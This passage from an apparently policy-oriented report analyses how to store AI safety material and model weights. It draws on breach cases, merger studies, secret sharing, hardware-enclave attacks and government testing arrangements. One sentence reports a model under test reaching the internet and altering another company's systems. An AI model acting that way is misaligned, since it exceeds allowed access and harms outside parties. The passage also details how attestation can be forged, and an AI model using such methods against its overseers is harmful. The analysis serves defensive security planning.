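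Pooling the surveys made sense because a regulator can't rank sites it doesn't know about. The programme also improved security. More than a third of inspections found gaps, according to CISA's page *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, which urged Congress to renew the programme. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. CISA stopped collecting material but kept what it had, and the system stayed connected.

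The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device. Attackers had begun exploiting flaws in these devices in December 2023, before a patch existed. CISA applied Ivanti's temporary fixes on January 11 and ran Ivanti's detection tool every day, but the intruder bypassed both, a senior official said in CyberScoop's *Ivanti-linked breach of CISA potentially affected more than 100,000 individuals*. The intruder had access from January 23 to 26 and installed a web shell, a program for running commands on the device remotely. Ivanti released a full patch on January 31.

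CISA detected the intrusion within three days, while OPM took nearly a year to detect its own. CISA's director credited an outside researcher and a supplier with noticing it, while Cybersecurity Dive credited the agency's own scanning systems. CISA didn't write to the affected companies until June 20, nearly five months later. It had never collected addresses for the workers whose names the companies had submitted for terrorism checks, so it had to ask the companies to warn them.

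Nobody knows whether the intruder took anything. In that letter, CISA (2024) said it had found no evidence of theft and that encryption protected all the data. The Department of Homeland Security had been less reassuring in an April notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025), a US senator, later published. Copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same system, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them. Because the system was very old and CISA could see so little of what happened inside it, the agency could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence". The terrorism checks alone involved 506,191 people.

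CISA hadn't identified the attacker when it issued the notice, but it described the methods as consistent with those of state-sponsored groups. Security companies blamed hackers linked to China for the wider attacks on Ivanti devices. Those attacks hit many organisations, and the same flaws exposed a second CISA system, so the intruder may not have chosen CSAT for its contents. If so, pooling increased how much a successful attack could expose but didn't attract this one.

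The plants needed their security plans to run their own sites, so the store held only copies, which gave thieves an extra target. Without the store, a thief would have had to break into thousands of companies to get the same collection. Some of those companies may also have used Ivanti devices, but each break-in would have yielded only one company's plans. CISA needed the surveys to compare sites, but it could have left the detailed plans at the plants for its inspectors to read there. It could also have disconnected the store when the programme lapsed. The terrorism checks had stopped almost six months before the intrusion, and the names submitted for them had served no current purpose since then.

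### A Danish register and its authorised users

Denmark's national population register holds names, addresses and identity numbers for about 11 million people. In September 2026, intruders exploited a Danish company's legitimate access to obtain data on about 8.8 million of them, according to *Data breach at Denmark's national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026). They ran a very large number of automated searches to find valid identity numbers. Officials did not notice irregular activity until October 2, and they announced the breach three days later without saying who was responsible. The intrusion reportedly involved the password "123456" and attack code written by AI, according to *Denmark Data Breach Exposes 8.8M People* (Gonzales, 2026).

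The register's defences hardly mattered once the intruders could pose as a customer. A shared store has to admit its users, so a thief needs to fool only the most careless of them. A cap on how many people one company could look up would have contained the breach even though the intruders had that company's password. Dividing the register by region would also have helped, if each company could search only the regions it needed. Deleting old entries would have helped too. Denmark has just over six million residents, so at least two and a half million of the people affected had died or moved abroad.

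### Custodians that did better

Good custodians are harder to study than bad ones because a theft that never happens seldom prompts an inquiry. Scattered Castles, a store shared by several intelligence agencies, comes close to being an example of a good one. Officials said it escaped the breach that compromised OPM's store, and its managers' caution about joining a weaker custodian looks justified. However, no independent account of its defences is public, and nobody has shown that agencies were safer after joining it than they had been alone.

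Hospital mergers are another case of moving data to a larger custodian. In the American Hospital Association's *Mergers help health systems keep patient data secure* (2019), the association's top lawyer argued that larger systems can spend more on technology and security experts. This is the basic case for pooling, but the association is an interested party because it represents hospitals, and the lawyer gave no figures.

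Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, studied US hospital deals closed between 2009 and 2022 and found that breaches could fall when a deal involved a publicly traded hospital company. Of the 880 deals in the summary statistics, 218 involved a party that reported a breach at some point. The statistics imply that only 2 of the 86 deals with a publicly traded buyer did so, or about 2%, compared with 27% of the rest. Clement attributes the publicly traded companies' advantage to better procedures, training and internal controls.

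This is the strongest numerical evidence here for a well-run custodian, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Clement matched deals to breaches by organisation name, which would miss any breaches that a large listed company's hospitals reported under their own names. Listed buyers may also choose healthier hospitals to begin with.

### Size and mergers

Larger hospitals seem to suffer more breaches. In Clement's data, the hospitals being bought averaged $454 million in revenue and 375 beds in deals with a breach, compared with an implied $217 million and about 255 beds in the others. But a few giant hospitals pull the averages up, and in some deals the breach was at the buyer or the seller. Like the studies that Arce reviewed, these figures show the direction of the effect but not how much the risk rises when a store doubles in size.

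Mergers come closer to an experiment, because two organisations become one on a known date. Hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do, so Clement compared each deal with others that closed at least two years later. Over the period from a year before closing to a year after, the chance of a reported breach was about 6% for the merging hospitals and 3% for those that had yet to merge. Hacking accounted for most of the increase. Breaches caused by employees, through carelessness or dishonesty, rose by about 30%, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

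| Period | Chance of a hacking breach, hospitals merging later | Chance of a hacking breach, merging hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the deal closes | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Year after the deal closes | 0.38% | 1.19% |
| Both years | 0.52% | 2.6% |

The split by year is the most useful result for anyone planning a shared store. About 60% of the total rise in the table came before closing. Clement attributes this early rise to publicity, since the two hospitals can't have begun to combine their computers before the deal closes. Hackers who see news of a purchase learn that a hospital has money, perhaps enough to pay a ransom. After closing, staff have to connect incompatible systems, which opens new security gaps. Clement's regressions, which adjust for other differences between the deals, show a similar split but larger increases, of 1.98 percentage points before closing and 1.62 after.

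The separation isn't perfect. Technical staff may be busy preparing for the merger before it closes, so some of the early rise could come from neglected defences. The publicity also continues after closing, when its effect would be attributed to incompatible systems. The study measures the effect of becoming more visible and looking richer, which is related to but distinct from the effect of holding more patient records.

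Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, also found that companies that made more mergers had more breaches, in a study of 5,072 listed US companies between 2004 and 2021. They attribute this to the complexity of the combined organisation, particularly when the two companies are unlike each other. Their result makes it less likely that Clement's finding is peculiar to hospitals. But a company also becomes a more attractive target as it grows, so a count of mergers and breaches can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of growth.

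Only part of this carries over to a store of AI safety material. Five developers can deposit test results without connecting their networks, so the custodian can avoid most of the problems that follow a merger. But a new international store would still be front-page news before it held anything, so its defences should be working before the announcement, and it should take in the most sensitive material last.

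### What breach records leave out

The three breaches described here are famous because they were large, and the rules for reporting breaches also favor large ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had to notify people because the incident involved the personal data of at least 100,000. If six custodians had each held a sixth of the names from the terrorism checks, a breach at one of them would have involved about 84,000 people and fallen below that threshold. The law behind Clement's data likewise makes the government publish only breaches that affect more than 500 people. If two clinics with 300 patient records each merged and then lost all 600, the breach would be published, even though the same losses at separate clinics would not be. Pooling can therefore raise the number of recorded breaches even if thieves succeed no more often.

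Uneven recording of breaches can greatly distort comparisons between large and small organisations. Suppose 1,000 large organisations and 10,000 small ones each have a 2% chance of a breach in a year. That gives 20 breaches at large organisations and 200 at small ones. If the records include 90% of the breaches at large organisations and 5% of those at small ones, they will list 18 and 10 respectively. The breach rate for large organisations will then appear 18 times as high as the rate for small ones, although the true rates are equal.

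Differences in detection also bias the record of breaches. OPM found its intruders with a tool it had recently installed, and CISA still can't say what data left its own system. A small company with no such tools and few logs may never learn of a theft. A custodian with excellent monitoring could therefore be safer than a careless one even if it reports more breaches.

The largest breaches also make averages unreliable. Clement puts the number of victims of US healthcare breaches in 2022 at more than 40 million. The theft of OPM's clearance files alone affected more than half as many people. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose breaches become a fifth as common with each tenfold increase in size. Each size class then does twice as much total harm as the class below it. With four classes, the totals are in the ratio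 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the largest class does just over half the harm. If larger stores made a fifth class possible, it would add 16, more than the other four combined. The real frequency could fall faster or slower with size, and a handful of famous cases is too few to estimate the rate.

For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence that a large store is safe. OPM went about seven years from its 2005 announcement to the first known intrusion. A store with a 35% chance of a breach every year has a one in twenty chance of going seven years without one, so seven years without a breach can't rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Depositors will learn more from hiring a team to attack the store and checking whether the custodian notices.

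## Ways to divide custody and how each one fails

Besides having one shared store or none, developers and regulators can divide the material into compartments, give several custodians a full copy each, split a secret into pieces, or leave the material with its owner and answer questions about it there. To compare these options, suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of a breach each year, independent of the others.

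### Compartments and copies

If five developers each store their own material and each has an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, though each breach exposes only one company's secrets. Separate custody also makes it harder for overseers to compare developers and leaves them without a record held outside the companies.

A partitioned store keeps everyone's material at one institution, in compartments with separate machines, passwords and staff. If each company has its own compartment, a dishonest employee can reach only one company's material. But analysts who compare companies need access to several compartments, and a thief who takes over an analyst's account gets the same access. The custodian could instead divide the store by subject, with biology tests in one compartment and cyber tests in another. Specialists can then compare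 companies within a single compartment, but a thief who wants biology tests can get every company's in one break-in.

If a store is split into five equal compartments, each with the same 10% annual chance of a breach as the undivided store, the expected loss stays the same, because breaches are five times as common and each does a fifth of the harm. But if breaches are independent, the chance of losing everything in one year falls from 10% to one in 100,000. Smaller compartments may also attract fewer attacks, which is the effect behind the √K rule. The custodian must pay for duplicate equipment and staff. Partition fails when the compartments share an administrator's account, a backup system or a network, as OPM and the Interior Department did.

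Replicated custody protects against tampering as well as loss, because if someone alters one of five copies, comparing it with the other four reveals the change. But any one breach exposes everything, so the chance of a complete theft rises to 41%. Custodians who mainly want to detect tampering can avoid this added risk by having one of them hold the file while the others hold its cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if the file does. A thief can't rebuild a long file from its fingerprint, but can easily recover something short, such as a single test score, by guessing values until one matches.

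### Splitting a secret

Split custody usually relies on a method from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, so Shamir used a mathematical curve instead.

Suppose five custodians want to share the number 7 so that any three can recover it. They pick two random numbers, here 6 and 2, and use them to form the curve 7 + 6x + 2x². Custodian 1 receives the curve's value at x = 1, custodian 2 its value at x = 2, and so on. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. At x = 1 the curve equals 15, so custodian 1 receives 2. The five shares are 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9.

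Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation reduces to:

**Secret = 3 × first share − 3 × second share + third share**

That gives 6 − 3 + 4 = 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. A thief who steals the shares of custodians 1 and 2 knows only that the secret is 3 plus the third share. The third share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each would give a different secret, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret. Faster computers do not weaken this protection, because it doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult.

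If custodians split a model's weights directly, each share would be as large as the weights, so they would more likely encrypt the weights and split the short key. The encrypted file can then sit on an ordinary server, but a thief may copy it and wait years for a chance to get the key.

Shamir recommended replacing the shares often by drawing a new random curve through the same secret, so that a thief can't combine shares stolen at different times. If the shares never change, thieves working together have a 77% chance of collecting three of the five within ten years. Issuing new shares every year and destroying the old ones reduces that chance to 8.2%. The custodians must also expel intruders, since one who is still inside can copy the new share.

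The threshold also determines who controls the store. If opening it takes three of five shares, any three custodians can open it or keep it shut, whatever the other two want. Depositors who fear a particular government should make sure it can't command three custodians. Shamir also showed how to give an important member more than one share, so a lead regulator with two shares could open the store with one partner instead of two.

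### Comparing the designs

The table adds a separate 10% chance that each custodian loses what it holds, for instance in a fire or through a mistake.

| Arrangement | Thief can read something | Thief can read everything | Some material is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five compartments | 41% | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five full copies | 41% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Shares, any three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
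| Shares, all five needed | 0.001% | 0.001% | 41% |

The 0.86% is the chance that at least three of the five custodians suffer a breach in the same year. It slightly overstates the danger because it includes cases where three unrelated thieves each steal one share and learn nothing.

The larger error is treating breaches as independent, which understates the risk of theft. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of a single failure that exposes all five custodians' shares, such as a flaw in software they all use. The chance of theft from the three-of-five arrangement becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.9914, or about 2.8%, mostly from the shared failure. Requiring four shares instead of three would only reduce this to 2.0%, and would raise the chance of permanently losing the material from 0.86% to 8.1%. Halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce the chance of theft to 1.8%, compared with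 2.1% from halving every custodian's own risk.

Custodians can reduce the common-mode risk by using different software, suppliers and cloud companies. But this could leave some of them with worse products or with systems their staff know less well, which would make those custodians easier to breach. If variety eliminated the 2% common-mode risk but raised each custodian's own chance of a breach from 10% to 15%, the chance of theft would be 2.7%, almost the same as before.

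### Shared suppliers and software

Nobody has measured the common-mode risk for a store of AI safety material, but recent cryptocurrency thefts show how such failures happen. On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after obtaining three valid signatures on one transaction, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Bybit required several people to approve each transfer from the wallet. Unlike in Shamir's scheme, each signer has a complete key, but both arrangements are meant to make a thief defeat several people.

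The thieves deceived all the signers at once by compromising the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the web interface they all used, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The altered interface worked normally until Bybit moved money from the targeted wallet. It then displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers could have checked the details on their own hardware devices but did not, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The article also reports that the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. The custodians of a shared store would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if they all approved access requests through one supplier's interface.

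Separate custody can fail in the same way. In 2026, thieves took between $86 million and $93 million from more than 300 people who each kept their own keys on a device made by Ledger (White, *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*). Ledger said the devices appeared to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip that captured the owner's recovery phrase and sent it to the thieves over a mobile network.

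In November 2026, a thief took about $12 million from Chainflip, a currency-swapping service that divides its signing key among 150 computers and needs 100 of them to approve a transaction. Chainflip also changes the key every three days (White, *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). A thief is very unlikely to have broken into 100 computers one at a time in three days, so a weakness they shared is a better explanation. Chainflip says it has found how the key was exposed but hasn't published the details.

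Cryptocurrency attracts more thieves than test results would, because thieves can spend it immediately. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a safety store would be attacked this way, but any store whose custodians buy from the same supplier is vulnerable to such an attack.

### Reassembly, weak members and emergencies

Split custody protects material while nobody is using it. To run a model, someone has to combine the shares to recover the key and then decrypt the weights, and during that time the whole secret is in one place. An intruder who is already there only has to wait, as the OPM intruders did for months in its network before taking the clearance files. If there is a 10% chance that an intruder is hiding on the machine where the custodians combine their shares, the chance of theft rises from 0.86% to 10.8%, slightly worse than for a single store. Shares therefore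 suit material that people rarely open. Custodians who need to open a secret often can use methods in which each of them performs part of the decryption. The key then never exists in one place, but the decrypted file still does.

A careless custodian adds more to the chance of theft when every custodian holds a full copy than when each holds a share. If one of five custodians has a 50% chance of a breach and the rest stay at 10%, the chance of theft rises from 41% to 67% with full copies, and from 0.86% to 2.8% with three-of-five shares. But shares lose much of this advantage if the custodians' systems are connected, because a thief may use the weakest system to get into the others. University of Auckland's *Why banks need to boost their cybersecurity investments* (2023) describes this problem in banking, where the security of banks that share services can come to depend on the least protected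 bank.

Split custody can also keep out the people who need the material. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, divided the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the results. One trustee lost his part, so the society had to annul the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It decided to repeat the vote with a key that any two trustees could use. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a part, that change would reduce the chance of failure from 14% to 0.7%, but it would also let two dishonest trustees read the votes without the third.

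Custodians are slow to respond more often than they lose a share for good. If each of five custodians has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that at least three do so is 99%. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps on a holiday weekend, the chance that at least three respond falls to 32%, which is lower than the 40% chance for a single store with the same staff. Custodians can pay for staff on call at all hours and hold regular drills. They can also agree on a lower threshold for emergencies, but a thief who can fake an emergency then needs fewer shares. It is safer to keep whatever responders need urgently, such as instructions for fixing a flaw, outside the split store.

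### Backups protect against destruction but not theft

Some economic research appears to support giving sensitive records to more holders. Garratt and Schilling (2024), in *Optimal Data Security with Redundancies*, modelled three banks that trade with one another, so that two banks have a record of each payment. A successful attack destroys a bank's records, and the chance of one is α. Bank A can rebuild its records from those of B and C, so it loses data only if attackers hit A and at least one of the others:

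**Chance that a bank loses data = 2α² − α³**

With α at 0.1 the chance is 0.019, compared with 0.1 for a bank with no backup.

Backups also encourage free-riding. A ignores the benefit its security spending brings to B and C, and they do the same, so all three spend less than would be best for them jointly. Garratt and Schilling then add a public body that sees every payment, like Fedwire, the US central bank's payment system. If its chance of being successfully attacked is also 0.1, and the banks don't change their behaviour, the chance that A loses data falls to 0.0019. In the model, however, the banks respond by spending less. A third party that chooses its security well can still leave everyone better off, but it can't get the banks to spend as much as would be best for them jointly.

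Garratt and Schilling's worked example shows how severe the free-riding can become. The table uses one set of its values, in which a bank's data is worth 1, a unit of security costs 0.5, and each unit cuts the chance of a successful attack by about 86%. The last column follows from the model's assumption that a bank always loses its privacy in a successful attack, even if it can recover the data.

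| Who chooses the level of security | Chance that attackers breach a given bank | Chance that a bank loses data | Chance that some of its data is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank for itself | 39% | 25% | 78% |
| A planner, for all three banks | 28% | 14% | 63% |
| A third party with its own full record, then each bank | 100% | 8.3% | 100% |

With the third party present, the banks stop spending on security altogether. As they cut their spending, they offset the third party's improvements, and the chance of losing data stays at 25%. Once they have nothing left to cut, further improvements lower that chance. The model includes only the income banks lose when data is gone. Real banks also lose customers when thieves publish their records, so they would not cut their spending to zero. But the example shows how an arrangement can be the best of the three for recovering data and the worst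 for keeping it secret.

Backups reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft, even if nobody free-rides, and they can't make a stolen file secret again. With α at 0.1, the chance that thieves breach at least one of the three banks and expose some of A's data is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, about 14 times the 0.019 chance of losing it. The chance that they obtain all of A's data, either from A or from B and C together, is 0.109. Adding a third party with the same α raises the chance of some exposure to 0.344.

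Careless partners give a custodian more reason to protect its records from destruction, because it can't count on theirs, but less reason to protect them from theft, because the material may be stolen from a partner anyway. Suppose five custodians hold full copies. One that eliminates its own 10% risk reduces the overall chance of theft by 6.6 percentage points if the other four also have a 10% risk, but by only 0.6 points if they each have a 50% risk. Good custodians may then give up on security, so a group that shares full copies needs a minimum standard and someone to enforce it.

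### Adding a copy or moving the only one

Whether a depositor keeps the original often matters more than how the custodians divide what they receive. The table starts with a developer and assumes that it and every custodian each have a 10% chance of a theft and a 10% chance of losing the material by accident.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of losing the material for good |
|---|---|---|
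| Developer keeps the only copy | 10% | 10% |
| Developer keeps it and adds a copy in one shared store | 19% | 1% |
| Developer keeps it and adds a copy in three-of-five shares | 10.8% | 0.09% |
| Developer moves the only copy to one shared store | 10% | 10% |
| Developer moves the only copy into three-of-five shares | 0.86% | 0.86% |

An extra copy adds a target. It raises the risk by 9 percentage points if it is kept whole but by only 0.8 points if it is split, or 2.6 points if the split copy also carries a 2% common-mode risk. A developer can move the original instead of adding a copy, but only if it no longer needs the material every day, as with old test results, closed incident reports or the weights of a retired model.

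If the custodian is meant to hold the only copy, the depositor has to delete all of its own, including backups and the files on employees' laptops. It is hard to prove that no copy remains, so the custodian should count the deposit as an extra copy unless the depositor can show where the material was stored and how it was erased. Before erasing anything, the depositor should test whether it can get the material back from the custodian.

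### Sending questions to the data

Overseers who need answers more than the files themselves can leave the material with the developer. An overseer sends a question or a program, the developer runs it on its own machines, and only the result leaves. This avoids creating another store of sensitive material that could be stolen. However, the developer has to keep its data in a form that outsiders can query, and overseers depend on its cooperation for every request.

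The developer could also run the program on altered data. If the developer had deposited a fingerprint of each record when the record was created, an overseer could detect later changes, but not a record that was false from the start.

Answers can also reveal more than intended. Suppose an overseer may ask for the total number of incidents at any group of developers. If the total is 12 for all five developers and 9 for the four other than developer A, the overseer can work out that A had 3. The service can refuse questions about groups that differ by one member, add small random errors to its answers or limit the number of questions. Each measure makes the answers less useful, but without any limit, automated queries can extract a large part of a database, as happened in the thefts from Denmark's register.

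Computation on encrypted data removes the need to trust whoever runs the program. Shamir's shares allow a simple version. Suppose a second developer splits the number 3 among the same custodians, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 receive 8, 8 and 3. Each adds this to its share of the first developer's number, 7, and the results are 10, 9 and 7. The recovery formula then gives 30 − 27 + 7 = 10, the sum of the two developers' numbers, although no custodian has seen either one. With only two developers, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's, so the method hides individual figures only when more developers take part.

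Homomorphic encryption, a related method, lets a single computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Both methods work well for totals, averages and checking whether two lists contain the same flaw. They are much slower than ordinary computing for heavy work such as running a large model. Neither can detect a false number that a developer enters, and a thief who steals a homomorphic encryption key can read everything encrypted with it.

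### Protected hardware

Protected hardware is a faster way to keep material hidden while a computer uses it. The processor encrypts the memory a program runs in, so the people who operate the machine can't read it. In a step called attestation, the processor also signs a report of which software it has loaded, so a remote user can check the software before sending anything secret. A developer could load its weights into such a machine and an overseer could load its test questions, without either seeing the other's material.

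The slowdown from confidential computing has become small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same server with protection on and off. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3% when they ran models and by 10–13% when they trained them, while it slowed poorly configured systems by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds.

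Researchers have broken secure enclaves repeatedly since 2025. An attack called TEE.fail uses a device built from less than $1,000 in parts, and it also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product does not promise to stop such physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is the threat this hardware is supposed to resist. Schneier's standard is the right one for a shared store, because the party that houses the machine is often the one the others don't trust.

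In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed that a $159 device could interfere with protected machines on both Intel and AMD processors and, on Intel's, forge attestation reports. An attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest through software. The paper lists dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways to get physical access. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. He proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for its chip, so that a distant user can check who guards the machine. The certificate doesn't help if that organisation's own staff are the attackers.

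Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. Mior and Skyfall, which researchers disclosed in November 2026, let whoever controls an AMD server's software read data from the protected machines on it. Mior can also alter that data and fake the attestation report, and it read and wrote memory successfully in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors, whose attestation depends on that secret.

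A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could also divert a user's connection to a compromised server after the user had checked a genuine one. The team tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

Protected hardware still stops a curious employee or an intruder who has not gained full control of the server. It is much weaker against a state that can send someone into the building or compel the operator to cooperate. The parties to a joint store should therefore keep the machine where none of them can enter alone, and load only the material each job requires. They also need to be able to do without the machine for months. AMD had firmware ready for Mior in August 2026 but did not plan to give server makers a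 further update until December. A cautious custodian would keep the most sensitive material off those machines until it had installed both updates.

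## Model weights: escrow, government copies and holding at source

Depositing model weights in escrow usually creates another copy that thieves could steal, so the value of a deposit depends on its purpose. Escrow could serve four purposes, only one of which clearly requires a complete copy outside the developer's control.

| Purpose | Must a full copy leave the developer? | What could serve instead |
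|---|---|---|
| Proving which model a tester examined | No | A fingerprint of the weights, held by a third party |
| Inspecting a model | Usually not | Supervised work on the developer's machines |
| Keeping a model available if its developer fails | Yes | Nothing, though the copy can be encrypted and offline |
| Enforcing a pause | No | A legal order, or control over the computers |

### Whether each purpose needs a copy

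Proving a model's identity is the easiest purpose to serve without a copy of its weights. Before a test begins, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights while the tester watches, and a third party records it. If an accident happens a year later, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the file the developer is running and compares it with the record. Computing the fingerprint of a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes on a machine that reads one gigabyte per second. The third party has to protect the record from alteration, but stealing it would do almost no harm.

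A match proves only that two files are identical. Even a small update after the test produces a mismatch, as does compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run, and the fingerprint doesn't show whether the change mattered. The developer therefore has to register every version it releases, along with the program that converts one version into another, so that an inspector can repeat the conversion.

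A dishonest developer could also show the inspector the tested file while serving customers from a different one. The inspector can send the same questions to the public service and the inspected copy and compare the answers. However, filters and hidden instructions around the public version can make the answers differ even when the developer is honest.

Inspectors who study a model's inner workings need to run calculations on its weights but rarely need to take them away. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, observed in a study of weight security that most uses don't require free access to the full weights. It recommended a software interface that lets authorised people work with a model while making the weights hard to copy. Inspectors could use such an interface on the developer's premises.

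If the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer may see what the inspectors ask. That matters when the questions are secret, as in a classified test of cyber abilities. A government then has to choose between exposing its questions and bringing the weights to its own site. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access by governments from access by independent evaluators and by cybersecurity researchers. Evaluators and researchers seldom have classified questions, so they have a much weaker claim to a copy of the weights.

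Continuity requires a copy that survives the developer. A second data centre protects against fire, but not against the developer going bankrupt or deciding to delete an embarrassing model. Reviving a model takes its design, the software around it and enough specialised chips, as well as the weights. The deposit should therefore include the design and software, and the escrow agreement should name someone who has the chips. In a bankruptcy, a court may be able to transfer the weights to a buyer like any other asset. Escrow adds most when nobody would otherwise keep paying for storage, or when investigators want a retired model that its developer would rather erase.

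An escrowed copy of the weights does not help enforce a pause, because the developer can keep using its own. A government can halt a release by legal order without possessing the model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank objects to the secrecy of these measures and their lack of explicit authority from Congress.

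Both measures restricted who could use a finished model. It is harder to stop a developer from using a model internally or training the next one, because outsiders can't easily see either. An overseer could hold part of the key that unlocks the developer's own weights, so the model couldn't start without the overseer's consent. But the developer might have kept an unlocked copy, a model already running would keep running, and the lock wouldn't prevent a new training run. Monitoring the computers would do more to enforce a pause than holding the weights.

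Custody doesn't help once a developer has published its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers then lose control, though export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, likewise argues that a ban could cover the platforms that distribute such models and the cloud companies that run them.

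### What governments receive for testing

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any body holding the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) in escrow, though a confidential arrangement could exist. The US government has access to frontier models for testing, and one of its laboratories has run a commercial model on its own machine.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST, the center's parent agency, describes evaluations before release and other research in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, and the center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased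 models.

Testing will take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether the government will have a copy of the weights on its own computer or officials will use a secure room to reach a model on the developer's machines.

Developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing the safeguards makes little difference if someone steals the weights, because the thief can often remove them anyway, sometimes within minutes for published models, according to MacCarthy. It matters more if someone steals a tester's password, because they can then use an unrestricted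 model without copying anything.

Unlike an encrypted copy in a vault, a model that someone is testing may also do harm itself. MacCarthy reports that during a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because Irregular, an independent testing company, had misconfigured the setup, and that the model altered another company's internal systems.

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 may create something closer to a store of model weights. The order in the Federal Register left open whether the government would receive weights. But on August 4, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. If so, the government would presumably hold copies of the weights. Officials from several offices would take part in the review,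 which would increase the number of people who need access.

On September 9, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that sources still considered it an open question who would have access to the models or review them. Companies can't judge the arrangement's security without knowing this.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The government would therefore receive each model shortly before its release, when a thief would want it most. If five developers each submitted four models a year and the government deleted each copy after 30 days, it would hold fewer than two models at a time on average. If it never deleted any, it would have 20 after a year. Developers should ask for proof that all copies, including backups, have been deleted.

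The clearest case of a government site running commercial weights is a research project. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that it planned to move to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the model as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August the machine was running o3, then the company's latest reasoning model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratories use the model for their own work instead of keeping it for release under agreed conditions, so this isn't escrow. But it shows that a developer will let its weights run on a government's classified network when both sides see a benefit.

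A testing centre may lack the money to guard model weights. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the US centre's $15 million budget is too small even for reliable assessments. Suppose the centre spent all of it on security and a thief valued a model's weights at $78 million, the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4. The contest model of attack and defence would then give the thief a 56% chance of success. The real chance may be much lower because the centre can borrow classified buildings and guards from other agencies.

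### What a thief gains from weights

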